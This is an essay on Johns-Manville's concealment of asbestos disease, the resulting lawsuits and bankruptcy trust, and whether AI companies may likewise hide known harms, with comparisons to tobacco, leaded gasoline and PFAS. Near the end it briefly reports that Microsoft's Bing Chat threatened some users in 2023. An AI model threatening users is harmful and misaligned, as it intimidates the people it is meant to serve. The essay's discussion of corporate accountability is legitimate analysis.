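# Johns-Manville's concealment of asbestos disease as a precedent for AI companies

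## What Johns-Manville knew about asbestos disease and what it kept quiet

Johns-Manville was the largest asbestos company in the United States for much of the twentieth century. In 1930 it employed about 10,000 people and made more than a thousand products in twelve factories, supplied by two mines. From the 1930s its executives worked with other manufacturers to limit what workers and the public learned about the diseases that asbestos dust causes, and in 1982 the company filed for bankruptcy because of the lawsuits that followed. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now cite the company, along with the tobacco and lead industries, as a precedent. They argue that the companies building the most capable AI models may also play down dangers they know about. Whether the precedent is a good one depends first on the facts of the case, which are more complicated than most retellings suggest.

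Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists heat, does not burn and can be woven into cloth. Builders, shipyards and carmakers used it in pipe covering, roofing, floor tile, cement and brake linings. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* (Lemen and Landrigan, 2017) reports that by the 1960s and 1970s Americans consumed more than 700,000 tons a year. Breathing the fibres scars the lungs. This disease, called asbestosis, leaves people steadily shorter of breath and can kill them. The fibres also cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, an otherwise very rare cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen. Lemen and Landrigan estimate that asbestos kills 12,000 to 15,000 Americans a year, about 60 per cent of them through lung cancer.

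All of these diseases appear years after exposure begins. Johns-Manville's staff listed the delays in a *Statement/Background Paper* (1967) drafted for answering journalists, unions and shareholders: an average of 17 years of unprotected exposure before asbestosis, 20 to 40 years before lung cancer, and about 40 before mesothelioma. With delays this long, a factory's workers can seem healthy while their work is making them ill. During the Second World War, investigators for the US Navy and the Maritime Commission examined workers in four shipyards and found only three cases of asbestosis among the pipe coverers. They concluded that the trade was safe as long as dust stayed under a recommended limit, but most of the workers had been exposed for less than five years.

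### What doctors could read

Doctors knew about asbestosis by 1930. E. R. A. Merewether, a British physician, and C. W. Price, an engineer, had surveyed asbestos workers for the government's Factory Department, which published the results as *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs*. Of 363 workers, 26 per cent had asbestosis. The rate was 80 per cent among those with twenty years or more in the trade and zero among those with less than five.

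American doctors heard about asbestosis quickly. Barry Castleman, a public health specialist who wrote his doctoral thesis on the asbestos industry, gives the chronology in the *Report of Barry I. Castleman*, an expert report for a lawsuit. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* ran editorials on asbestosis in 1928 and 1930, and a 1932 bibliography listed sixty or more publications. American and Canadian life insurers were already refusing to sell policies to asbestos workers by 1918, according to a study from that year.

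The evidence on cancer came more slowly. Lynch and Smith (1935), two doctors in South Carolina, described a lung cancer in a man with asbestosis and knew of no earlier report. Richard Doll, the Oxford epidemiologist, recalled in *Pott and the prospects for prevention* (1975) that their paper attracted little attention. In 1938 a German author, Nordmann, called lung cancer an occupational disease of asbestos workers, based on six cases and on autopsy series in which about one in six people with asbestosis had lung cancer. Merewether published better data in 1949, reporting lung cancer in 31 of 235 autopsies on people with asbestosis (13.2 per cent), compared with 91 of 6,884 on people with silicosis, the equivalent disease from stone dust (1.3 per cent).

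In 1955 Doll found that men with heavy exposure in one asbestos factory had died of lung cancer at ten times the normal rate over thirty years, which in his view settled the question. In 1964 the New York physician Irving Selikoff and his colleagues showed that the danger extended well beyond the factories. Among 632 insulation workers, who installed asbestos products but did not make them, they counted 45 deaths from lung cancer, where they expected 6.6, and four from mesothelioma.

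### What the company did

Much of the private record comes from the Sumner Simpson papers, which lawyers for sick workers obtained in the 1970s. Simpson was president of Raybestos-Manhattan, a maker of brake linings, and he corresponded with Vandiver Brown, Johns-Manville's lawyer. (Some law-firm websites, *Five Decades of Deceit* among them, make Simpson the president of Johns-Manville. He never was.)

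In 1933, a little before those letters, Johns-Manville settled with eleven workers who had sued over asbestosis. By the usual account, it required the workers' lawyer to promise not to bring any more such cases. A quiet settlement is ordinary legal practice and, on its own, weak evidence of concealment. The promise is worse because it deprived other sick workers of a lawyer who had learned how to press the claim. After 1933, the company's leaders could hardly plead that asbestosis was a British problem.

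In 1929 representatives of the asbestos industry asked the Metropolitan Life Insurance Company to find out whether asbestos dust was a hazard in their plants. Anthony Lanza, the insurer's assistant medical director, published the results with McConnell and Fehnel in January 1935 as *Effects of the Inhalation of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs*, in the journal of the US Public Health Service. They wrote that at the time of the request the industry "appeared to be quite uninformed" of any disease caused by the dust. That may have been true in 1929, but by the time the paper was published, the statement served to excuse the industry.

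Lanza's team found asbestosis in 53 per cent of the workers it examined who had three or more years of exposure, according to Castleman's summary. Lemen and Landrigan, describing what is evidently the same survey, report X-ray changes in 87 per cent of those with more than fifteen years. Lanza's team thought that engineering controls could remove up to 75 per cent of the dust, judged anything further too expensive, and declined to propose a limit for dust in the air.

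According to *Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making*, a podcast sponsored by a mesothelioma law firm, lawyers for Johns-Manville asked Lanza to remove a sentence from the study, and he did. The sentence warned that asbestosis could kill by itself, without a second disease. The podcast is a partisan, secondary source, but the timing fits. *Dust diseases and the legacy of corporate manipulation of science and law* (Egilman et al., 2014) cites a letter to Brown from G. Hobart, of the Newark firm Hobart and Minard, dated 15 December 1934, less than three weeks before the study appeared.

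The missing sentence contained nothing new to specialists. Doctors in South Carolina had heard of a fatal, uncomplicated American case in 1927, and Merewether had written in 1933 and 1934 that British asbestosis victims died at an average age of 41. The omission mattered because of where the study was published. *Asbestos*, a history from the activist magazine Science for the People, points out that publication through the Public Health Service gave the industry-funded study the standing of a federal one.

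Lanza may not have needed much persuading. In 1932 he and Frank Meriwether had surveyed 1,140 workers at an asbestos manufacturer, and X-rays showed dust disease in 327 of them (29 per cent). Borron and colleagues reconstructed the survey in *An early study of pulmonary asbestosis among manufacturing workers* (1997). They found no surviving record of the original conclusions, but inferred from related papers that Lanza and Meriwether believed asbestosis was milder than silicosis. They also noted that 64 per cent of the affected workers had breathed other harmful dusts, mostly coal, in earlier jobs.

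The letters of autumn 1935 are harder to read charitably. The editor of *Asbestos*, the industry's trade magazine, asked Simpson whether she could now publish something on asbestosis. "Always you have requested that for certain obvious reasons we publish nothing," she wrote, adding that the magazine had respected his wishes. A November 1978 press report, reposted by Common Dreams (2024), quotes her letter and one that Simpson sent Brown a few days later, on 1 October, in which he wrote, "I think the less said about asbestos, the better off we are." In the same letter, Simpson said that British trade magazines had run a number of articles on the disease and that *Asbestos* had been "very decent" about not reprinting them. According to the law-firm podcast, Brown acknowledged that their attitude was "ostrich-like".

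This evidence is strong because the men concerned wrote it down at the time for each other, but it supports only a fairly narrow claim. The magazine had described asbestosis in its March 1930 issue, alongside advertisements from mining and manufacturing companies, so its silence began after that. Its readers worked in the trade. Simpson was keeping a British finding from American plant managers and customers, any of whom might have asked what to do about the dust.

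### The mice at Saranac

A year later, in November 1936, nine manufacturers, including Johns-Manville and Raybestos-Manhattan, agreed to fund experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in upstate New York, under the pathologist LeRoy Gardner. The fullest account is *The Saranac Coverup*, another episode of the same podcast. Its producer researched and wrote it with an AI model, so it needs checking against documents where possible. According to this account, the funders would own the results, which would be published only "if deemed desirable".

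One document shows that the ownership clause was real, or at least that the funders behaved as though it was. In October 1948 an executive of Keasbey & Mattison (1948), a Pennsylvania manufacturer and one of the nine, wrote to Brown that the laboratory's report was confidential and "the property of those who advanced the funds".

What Gardner found was alarming and also flawed. He had mice breathe long asbestos fibres for 15 to 24 months. By February 1943 he had results on eleven that had survived the exposure, and nine of them had malignant tumours, a rate of 81.8 per cent. Among mice that breathed other dusts for as long, the rate was about 19 per cent. (The podcast's hosts speak of a sixteenfold difference. The figures they give make it a little over four.)

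Gardner recognized that his mice came from a strain unusually prone to cancer and that he had not controlled their breeding. The strain alone could not explain why the asbestos mice did so much worse, since it should have raised the tumour count in every group. But without controlled breeding, he could not rule out that the asbestos mice happened to be more susceptible. He therefore told Brown that cancer "would better be omitted from the present report" until he had repeated the work, which he expected to take two or three years. He planned to use 500 mice bred for resistance and asked the National Cancer Institute for $10,000. Its committee refused in January 1944 because it considered the first result meaningless without genetic controls. Gardner died in October 1946 without having done the experiment.

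Up to that point a careful scientist had held back a weak result, which was not suppression. After his death the funders took over the decision, but the podcast and the surviving letter differ on the timing. The podcast says the companies resolved in early 1947 to keep out "objectionable material", meaning any relation between asbestos and cancer. Yet the Keasbey & Mattison executive was commenting on a text dated 30 September 1948, which still contained a paragraph headed "Neoplasm", the medical word for a tumour. He told Brown that the tumour experiments were inconclusive and that the entire paragraph should go. He also wanted human asbestosis moved to a separate, later report, and he accepted an invitation to discuss the matter over lunch in Johns-Manville's boardroom on 11 November. Either the laboratory had ignored the earlier resolution or the companies only settled the question that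 autumn. The letter is the better evidence, and it is enough to show manufacturers editing cancer out of a scientific report.

Gardner himself had called the finding "inconclusive", and the executive could have cited that in his own defence. But Gardner wanted the finding left out only while he tested it. The version that his successor, Arthur Vorwald, published in 1951 had no tumour figures, and the supplement that the laboratory had promised never appeared. Gardner's numbers did not reach a journal until 1995, when Gerrit Schepers, a later research director at Saranac, published them. Merewether's autopsy figures had come out in 1949, within months of that lunch, and gave the funders human evidence that pointed the same way as the mouse results.

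### The men with bad X-rays

In 1949 Kenneth Smith, a Johns-Manville doctor, reported on X-rays of the company's workers in Quebec. Some of the X-rays showed asbestosis in men who did not yet feel ill. Smith knew the scarring was permanent. He advised the company not to tell these men about their condition as long as they were not disabled. He reasoned that they could go on living and working untroubled, and that the company would keep the use of their experience. Plaintiffs' lawyers have since quoted his report in court.

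Doctors of the period often kept grave diagnoses from their patients, and Smith may have thought he was being kind. But a man with early asbestosis had more to lose from not knowing than a dying patient with few choices left, because he would go back to the mill and breathe in more of the asbestos that was scarring his lungs. Leaving would not have cured him, and an American paper of 1931 had already described patients who got worse after their exposure ended. It would still have stopped his dose from growing, and only the company was in a position to tell him he was sick.

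Charles Roemer's testimony supports this memorandum but is weaker evidence. Roemer had worked for Unarco, a smaller asbestos manufacturer. He described a meeting in the early 1940s with Vandiver Brown and his brother Lewis, Johns-Manville's president, at which one of the Browns called Unarco's managers fools for notifying employees who had asbestosis. Roemer said he asked whether Brown would let them work until they dropped dead. Baron & Budd, a law firm, quotes him as saying the answer was "Yes. We save a lot of money that way." This is the most famous quotation from the affair but among the least reliable, because Roemer gave his account decades after the meeting and his wording leaves open which brother called the managers fools. Smith's advice makes the policy believable even if the quotation is not exact.

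### How much was hidden

Historians disagree about how to interpret this record. Lilienfeld's *The silence* (1991) argues outright for conspiracy, saying that the industry and its insurers systematically developed and then suppressed information on asbestos and cancer, that warnings came late, and that hundreds of thousands of people died. Castleman and the journalist Paul Brodeur give similar accounts. *MetLife and its corporate allies* (Egilman and colleagues, 2013) extends the charge to Metropolitan Life, accusing it of manipulating research findings and promoting a dust standard it knew did not protect workers.

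The epidemiologist Philip Enterline and the historians Peter Bartrip and Rachel Maines take the other side. They stress in different ways that much of the evidence was in print, that the link with cancer remained uncertain before the 1950s, and that asbestos prevented fires. This literature is closely tied to litigation. Castleman set out his chronology as an expert witness, and Enterline swore an affidavit in 1991.

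The sceptics have the stronger case when they argue that manufacturers did not hide asbestosis from doctors. Castleman compiled his chronology to show that no manufacturer had an excuse for ignorance, but it is also the sceptics' best evidence, because it shows that doctors could read about the disease in any medical library.

For cancer, it is harder to say whether anyone would have acted sooner if the funders had published Gardner's mouse results in 1943. Doll counted only four occupational cancers that investigators had found because of laboratory results, so a fifth would have been unusual. The Cancer Institute's committee saw Gardner's result and dismissed it, and doctors had paid little attention to Lynch and Smith. Järvholm and Burdorf (2024), in *Asbestos and disease*, find that the major journals and textbooks highlighted the malignancies only in the late 1960s. The industry therefore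 cannot be blamed for all of Lilienfeld's death toll, since medicine was slow for its own reasons. But Johns-Manville could not plead honest uncertainty indefinitely. In 1967, twelve years after Doll's study and three after Selikoff's, its drafters still described the connection between asbestosis and lung cancer as "by no means clearly established". They suggested that new cancers among asbestos workers were to be expected anyway, because cancer was increasing in the general population.

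The same drafters wrote that asbestos had saved thousands of lives from fire and that most of its uses had no practical substitute. This argument has some merit. Theatres, ships and schools did burn, and a regulator in 1940 might reasonably have accepted some lung disease in return for fewer deaths by fire. But that would justify using asbestos with the dust kept down, not hiding a worker's X-ray from him.

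Workers did not read *The Lancet*, which is the usual reply to the claim that everything was in print. Selikoff made the same point in a line quoted by SourceWatch: "Expert knowledge is different from common knowledge." That is right, but some of the information did reach the general public. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* named asbestos as a harmful dust in 1940, and Castleman notes that newspapers and popular magazines had reported the cancer risk by 1950. A worker who went looking could have learned that the dust was dangerous, but not what his own chest film showed. Merewether had urged as early as 1930 that workers be taught a "sane appreciation of the risk", and it was practicable to tell them. If Roemer remembered correctly, Unarco was telling its workers, which the Browns thought foolish.

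## How the papers came to light and why the company went bankrupt

Even a worker who learned what was wrong with his lungs could seldom sue his employer. Workers' compensation laws gave injured employees fairly quick payments without proof of fault, and in exchange barred most suits against the employer. Even deliberate wrongdoing rarely allowed an employee to sue. California, for instance, raised the payment by half for "serious and willful misconduct", but by no more than $10,000. Time limits were another obstacle. Texas gave an injured person two years to sue, and manufacturers argued that the two years began with the exposure, long before anyone fell ill. Calhoun and Hiller, in *Coping with Insidious Injuries* (1988), a study of the Johns-Manville litigation, count only one suit that reached an appeals court before 1970.

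Compensation laws protected Clarence Borel's employers from lawsuits, but he could sue the asbestos manufacturers because he had never worked for them. He installed insulation for contractors, mostly in Texas, from 1936 until asbestosis disabled him in 1969. Borel knew the dust was bad for him, but he and the other insulators told each other that it "dissolves as it hits your lungs". In October 1969 he sued eleven manufacturers. Surgeons removed his right lung the following February and found mesothelioma, and he died before the trial. The jury put the damages at $79,436.24.

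Johns-Manville and five other manufacturers lost their appeal in *Clarence Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (Fifth Circuit, 1973). The judges held that a manufacturer must know what an expert in its field would know, and must test its products. According to the evidence, none of the six had ever tested how its insulation affected the men who installed it. Manufacturers had to warn workers of the danger even though asbestos was useful, because each worker had the right to decide for himself whether to take the risk. They could not leave the warning to the contractor. Each company was liable for the full damages because nobody could tell whose fibres had harmed Borel. He had sued in time because he had learned only in 1969 that he had asbestosis.

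The manufacturers' main defence was that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulators before about 1968. The court took the published medical literature as proof that they must have known. One expert witness spoke of "dozens and dozens" of articles before 1935, and the manufacturers' own expert agreed that the disease was common knowledge in the 1930s.

Johns-Manville asked for a rehearing and pointed to a label it had put on its packages in 1964. On the label, the company warned that inhaling asbestos "in excessive quantities over long periods of time may be harmful" and told workers to avoid breathing the dust. The judges replied that nothing on the label indicated a risk of fatal disease. They called the advice about breathing "black humor" because insulators had no way to follow it.

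### The letters in court

Borel's jury had found Johns-Manville negligent but not grossly negligent. His lawyers had proved what the company ought to have known, but they had no letters showing what its executives did about it.

The ruling led to many more suits against Johns-Manville, with 159 filed in 1976 and 792 in 1978. These suits involved discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. In 1976 the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned Kenneth Smith, the doctor who had advised the company not to tell men about their X-rays. The Multinational Monitor (1987) quotes his explanation of why the products had carried no warning. He said that if a caution label "would cut out sales", "there would be serious financial implications", and that the company had to weigh the label against those implications.

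A plaintiff's lawyer discovered the Sumner Simpson papers in 1977. In 1978 a congressional committee printed some of them, and James Price, a South Carolina judge, ordered a new trial in an asbestos case after reading the letters. He concluded that the industry, fearing lawsuits, had consciously tried in the 1930s to play down the danger and arguably to suppress news of it.

Johns-Manville had been telling juries that before 1964 there was too little medical evidence to call for warnings. The letters made that hard to believe, because they showed that the company had wanted a trade magazine to keep quiet about asbestos disease. By 1979 juries were awarding as much as $750,000. In 1981 a trial court for the first time ordered Johns-Manville to pay punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant. Insurance generally does not cover them.

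Two state supreme court rulings show how judges treated concealment. Reba Rudkin, who had worked for 29 years in Johns-Manville's plant at Pittsburg, California, alleged that the company had hidden the danger of asbestos from him and, once he was ill, had hidden the illness from him and his doctors. In *Johns-Manville Products Corp. v. Superior Court* (1980), five of the seven judges on the Supreme Court of California held that Rudkin could claim only workers' compensation for the disease itself, even if the company had knowingly concealed the risk. But they held that he could sue over any worsening of the disease caused by hiding the diagnosis, and that a jury could add punitive damages.

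At that stage of the case, the California judges had to assume that the allegations were true without deciding whether they were, and Rudkin died of lung cancer before anyone could test them at trial. Still, his account is close to what Smith had recommended in 1949. Justice Clark, dissenting, warned that employers would respond to the ruling by cutting back medical programmes. Employers who told workers their results had no reason to fear the ruling, but Clark had a point, because a company could also avoid liability for concealing diagnoses by not examining its workers.

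The letters were central to *Fischer v. Johns-Manville Corp*, which the Supreme Court of New Jersey decided in 1986. James Fischer had bagged and ground asbestos for one of Johns-Manville's customers between 1938 and 1945, and fell ill in 1977. His lawyers submitted the Simpson correspondence and the minutes of a December 1933 meeting with Raybestos-Manhattan, which recorded that "our past policy of keeping this matter confidential is to be pursued". They also showed that a research foundation had sent the company digests of medical articles, eleven of which, from 1936 to 1941, dealt with the hazards of asbestos to the lungs. Johns-Manville admitted that by the early 1930s it knew of asbestosis among people who worked with raw fibre at high concentrations. That admission covered Fischer's job, though not the work of men like Borel, who installed finished products.

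The jury awarded Fischer and his wife $91,000 in compensation, 80 per cent of it from Johns-Manville, and set the company's punitive damages at $240,000, more than three times its share of the compensation. On appeal the company argued that ordinary damages were already punishment enough. The court answered that punitive damages help to correct an advantage that manufacturers who know their product will injure people have when they pay only compensation. Such a manufacturer can estimate the damages, add them to the price and go on selling, while one that honestly does not know of the danger cannot do this and ends up worse off.

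The court worried that large early awards might leave nothing for people who fell ill later, but it thought a single state could not solve the problem. By then Johns-Manville had been in bankruptcy for almost four years.

### A solvent company in bankruptcy

The suits threatened the company partly because it had lost its insurance. In 1976 its insurers refused to renew their policies, saying that they could not estimate future claims. Its earlier insurers then disputed whether the insurer that had to pay was the one covering the company when a worker breathed the dust or the one covering it when he fell ill. Appeals courts disagreed, and most insurers paid nothing in the meantime. Johns-Manville sued 27 of them.

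The company was also a principal drafter of two bills in Congress, in 1977 and 1980, that would have paid victims standard sums and barred them from suing. Both would have drawn money from the federal government and from the tobacco companies, because smoking multiplies the cancer risk from asbestos. Neither bill reached a vote.

In August 1982 Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while a court settles what its creditors receive. The company was profitable and had assets of $2.3 billion at the end of 1981. It was the first *Fortune* 500 company to use bankruptcy against injury claims. A 1978 reform had made this possible by letting companies file without being insolvent and letting their reorganization plans cover liabilities that did not yet exist.

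The case for filing depended on those future liabilities. In 1982, the law professor Richard Epstein put the number of pending claims at about 16,500, with 500 more arriving each month, at a cost of over $40,000 each. By the company's own figures, most of that went to legal defense, which averaged $23,400 per claim, while the average plaintiff received $16,000. At $40,000 apiece, the pending claims would have cost about $660 million, and the company could have survived that because its net worth was just over $1 billion. But Epstein put the cost of all present and expected claims at more than $2 billion, by conservative estimates.

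Many of the people behind that larger figure were not yet ill. A man who had worked in a shipyard in 1965 might develop mesothelioma in 2000. He had nothing to sue for in 1982. If Johns-Manville paid every plaintiff in full as the cases came up, it might have no money left by the time he sued. Plaintiffs' lawyers nevertheless asked the court to throw out the petition as an abuse of bankruptcy law. Judge Burton Lifland refused, holding that the company need not wait "until its economic picture has deteriorated beyond salvation".

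Lawyers for the current claimants, the commercial creditors and a court-appointed representative of future victims then negotiated a plan, which the court accepted in December 1986. It set up the Manville Trust to pay everyone who had an asbestos disease or later developed one. The trust was to receive an expected $615 million in insurance money, $1.8 billion in bonds, $200 million in cash, a fifth of the company's profits after the first four years, and at least half of its shares. In return, the court sent all asbestos disease claims to the trust and barred anyone from suing the company over them again. The plan diluted existing shareholders' stock by 94 per cent.

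### What the trust paid

Austern (2002) testified to the US Senate on the trust's behalf that it had assets worth $2.05 billion when it began processing claims in November 1988. The trust set out to pay claims in full as they came in, and by 1990 it had so little cash that a federal court halted most payments. For two years, it had paid early claimants with money that later claimants would need, which the bankruptcy was meant to prevent.

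The parties renegotiated. Under the settlement in the Southern District of New York's *In Re Joint E. & S. Dist. Asbestos Litigation* (1995), the trust assigned a value to each disease and paid every claimant the same fraction of the value for their disease. Lederer (2005) confirmed in later testimony that the trust did not have enough money to pay anyone's claim in full.

By August 2002 the trust had paid over $2.9 billion to about 500,000 people, had $1.8 billion left, and was paying 5 per cent of each claim's value. The average payment was about $5,800, compared with the $16,000 that a plaintiff had typically won before the bankruptcy. The comparison is rough because the two groups were not equally ill. The trust also received claims from people whose lungs still worked normally, an issue the court took up in *In Re Joint East. & South. Dist. Asbestos Litig* (2002).

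By 2013 the rate had risen to 7.5 per cent. In a sample calculation in a document from the Pennsylvania General Assembly (2013), the trust valued a mesothelioma claim at $350,000, so it would have paid $26,250. At the 2002 rate it would have paid $17,500. Many victims had breathed dust from several companies' products and could claim from more than one trust. The sample lists eight trusts, including those of Fibreboard and Armstrong, two of the companies Borel had sued. Someone who qualified for all eight would have collected $154,680.

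Despite the Manville Trust's early shortage of cash, Congress adopted the model in 1994 by adding section 524(g) to the Bankruptcy Code. The section lets a court send all present and future asbestos claims against a company to a trust. Three-quarters of the claimants who vote must approve, someone must represent future victims, and the trust must be able to take a majority of the company's shares. The trust must also treat present and future claims in much the same way, which the Manville Trust had failed to do in its first years. Shelley, Cohn and Arnold (2008) report that dozens of companies had tried to use the section since 2000.

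### Was the bankruptcy fair?

Critics called the filing an escape. The journalist Paul Brodeur, who followed the suits from the plaintiffs' side, thought the company was using legal complexity to avoid responsibility, and one plaintiffs' lawyer told him the company was "the greatest corporate mass murderer in history". The company's later success seems to support their view. Columbia Business School's *How did Johns Manville's asbestos woes give birth to a turnaround?* presents the reorganization as a success that ended with Berkshire Hathaway buying the company.

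Calhoun and Hiller disagreed, arguing that the reorganization balanced the needs of present victims against those of future ones. They noted that the court had made Manville accept a much more costly plan than the company first proposed. Their argument is stronger, at least about the design. Continued lawsuits would have favoured whoever fell ill first, and because the trust held so much of the stock, the company's recovery helped to pay victims too. But the critics were right about the size of the payments, and shareholders in the 1980s bore the loss rather than the men who had written the letters.

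Epstein blamed the product liability law behind the suits. His complaint is strongest against a New Jersey ruling from July 1982, a few weeks before the filing. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1983), the state's supreme court held that a manufacturer could be liable for failing to warn of a danger even if science could not have discovered it at the time. That rule is hard to justify, since nobody can warn of an unknowable danger. But *Borel* had covered only dangers that a manufacturer could foresee, and Johns-Manville had known about asbestosis for half a century.

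Manville Corporation's press release *Declassified World War II Documents Reveal Navy Knew and Allowed Dangerous Asbestos* (1983) announced a suit alleging that the government had known of dangerous dust in wartime shipyards and had neither corrected it nor told the manufacturers. The company had some justification for asking the government to share the cost, because about half of the workers with intense exposure had worked in shipyards that the government owned or controlled. Its complaint about not being told is weaker, because its own lawyer had been discussing asbestosis with a competitor in 1935.

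Calhoun and Hiller also doubted that punishment was the best way to prevent such injuries. They argued that the threat of lawsuits can lead managers to withhold information, and they put more faith in collecting health data and publishing it early. Judge Price's reading of the letters supports them, since he thought the industry had kept quiet for fear of being sued. But a lawsuit also forced those letters into the open, more than forty years after Simpson and Brown wrote them.

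## The argument that AI companies may do the same

People who expect AI companies to behave as the asbestos manufacturers did argue mainly from incentives. None of them has produced anything from an AI company as plain as Simpson's letter to Brown. The companies they have in mind include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, make the fullest case, writing about technology companies in general with AI as one example. Their reasoning comes down to five steps:

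1. A company is often the first to learn that its product does harm, because it makes the product, tests it and hears from the people who use it.
2. Sometimes it cannot remove the harm and keep its profits, and disclosure would cost it sales or bring regulation.
3. Outsiders cannot check what it knows.
4. A company in this position will therefore tend to keep quiet or play the harm down.
5. AI companies are in this position.

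The argument depends mostly on its second step. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that companies often find faults in their products and usually fix them or pay for a recall. They worry about harms with no affordable fix, such as the cancers caused by asbestos and climate change, which Exxon researched in the late 1970s. They add that a company has an "incentive to control or suppress" research if it even suspects that the research might reveal such a harm. The easiest way to do that is not to run the study. Four Meta employees told Congress that the company had deleted evidence of risks to children who used its virtual-reality headsets, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data about the children. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect the children's privacy.

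As for the third step, technology companies hold the data on how people use their products, and their researchers sign non-disclosure agreements and need permission to publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, likewise finds that AI companies have the most complete information about their models' capabilities and risks. But anyone can question a chatbot once it is on sale, and researchers have found plenty of faults that way. Outsiders cannot see other people's conversations, the tests a company runs before release, or the models it has not released. They can therefore find a chatbot's prejudices by asking the right questions, but the effect of months of late-night conversations on lonely users may be visible only in the company's logs.

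The argument is also hard to support because, if it is right, outsiders will see little evidence for it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think the leaks so far point to a much larger volume of suppressed research. They may be right, but a leak shows only that a company hid one thing. The case for the fourth step therefore rests heavily on history, and the usual examples are famous because companies hid something. They show that concealment happens and how it works, but not how often companies choose it.

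### Asbestos, tobacco and leaded gasoline

Writers on AI tend to list these three industries together, but the companies behaved differently. The asbestos manufacturers mostly kept quiet, and asked a trade magazine to print nothing about the disease. The evidence against tobacco companies was already public, so they disputed it.

In 1950, five years before Richard Doll's asbestos study, he and Austin Bradford Hill reported in the *British Medical Journal* that lung cancer patients in London hospitals smoked far more than other people. In December 1953 the heads of the American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. The US Department of Justice later accused them of agreeing there on "a concerted public relations campaign intended to preserve their profits". By 1954, according to Wilson's *Taming Tobacco* (2026), they had set up a Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which hired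 scientists, paid for studies and told the press that the evidence was inconclusive; one tobacco executive wrote that doubt was "our product".

The doubt gave the tobacco companies more time. The Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, and two years later cigarette packs had to carry a warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Bommasani and colleagues recount that the companies had lobbied for that single mild line and fought a South Dakota bill to put a skull and crossbones on the pack. In 1998 the four largest companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years. They had also promoted sound research on asbestos as a cause of lung cancer, which drew attention away from cigarettes.

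The makers of leaded gasoline first offered reassurance and then controlled the research into its risks. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley's laboratory at General Motors found that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005) describes how scientists at Yale, Harvard and MIT privately warned the company that the compound was dangerous. When the Public Health Service asked about the risk, Midgley answered that General Motors had considered it very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". Sales began in 1923 under the name Ethyl, which avoided the word "lead". The company paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals, under a contract that let the company control the results and when they came out. Asbestos manufacturers made a similar arrangement at Saranac more than a decade later.

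In late October 1924, workers who made the additive at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent. Five died within about a week, though Kovarik also gives a total of seven for the refinery. On 30 October, Midgley poured the liquid over his hands in front of reporters and blamed the men for not following instructions. In a report released the next day, the Bureau of Mines called the danger to the public "seemingly remote". Critics pointed out that the bureau had kept its test animals' cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up.

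The Surgeon General held a conference in Washington in May 1925, which Needleman and Gee describe as a one-day trial in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the lead additive an "apparent gift of God". Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would come on so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public noticed. A month before the conference, Midgley had told chemists that science knew of no other material that could do what the additive did. But in 1921 he had driven a car from Dayton to Indianapolis on a blend containing 30 per cent alcohol to show engineers that alcohol worked.

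A government committee then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might prove harmful and urged the Public Health Service to keep investigating, which the service never did. For the next forty years the Ethyl Corporation and General Motors paid for all the studies of the additive. The leading authority was Robert Kehoe, who ran a laboratory that the industry had founded. Kehoe found lead in factory workers who did not handle the additive, and later in farmers outside Mexico City. He concluded that lead in the body was natural and, at those levels, harmless. In the 1960s and 1970s independent scientists showed that people carried hundreds of times more lead than people had before the industrial revolution.

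Everyone at the 1925 conference already knew, without an insider's help, that lead was poisonous. The companies won the argument there publicly, then made sure that no one else funded an effort to reopen it.

### Which history fits which argument

Bak-Coleman and colleagues' argument needs a company that knew of a harm before anyone else. They use asbestos as their example, saying that its manufacturers were among the first to notice the disease because their own employees fell ill. Johns-Manville fits this less well than they suggest. Doctors outside the company had written about both asbestosis and lung cancer before Gardner had any results from his mice. The company's private knowledge was narrower, consisting of Gardner's mouse results and which of its own workers had scarred lungs.

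The chemical company DuPont may be a better example. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay on AI policy, recounts that around 1961 DuPont's toxicologists linked low doses of PFAS, a family of synthetic chemicals, to enlarged livers in rats. The company suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up. The essayist believes something similar is happening with AI, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect because small changes to an AI model can affect its safety.

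In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) use the tobacco industry as a precedent to argue against demands that governments wait for solid evidence of harm before regulating AI. They describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook", in which an industry pays for biased research, uses it to cast doubt on a risk, and then cites the doubt as a reason to wait. To illustrate this, they print a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco next to a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California AI bill, and ask readers to guess which is which.

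The resemblance proves little, because people who are right to ask for more evidence use the same words. Tobacco companies attacked established findings, whereas the Californian bill dealt largely with catastrophes that had not happened, which a sceptic with no financial interest could honestly doubt. The tobacco comparison works better for harms that researchers have already measured. For other harms, Casper and colleagues sensibly argue that when evidence is scarce, the first rules should make companies produce it.

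They also give an example of a company staying silent. In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat found that it sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. It could not have hidden the threats, because users had seen them, but it withheld an explanation that other developers could have learned from.

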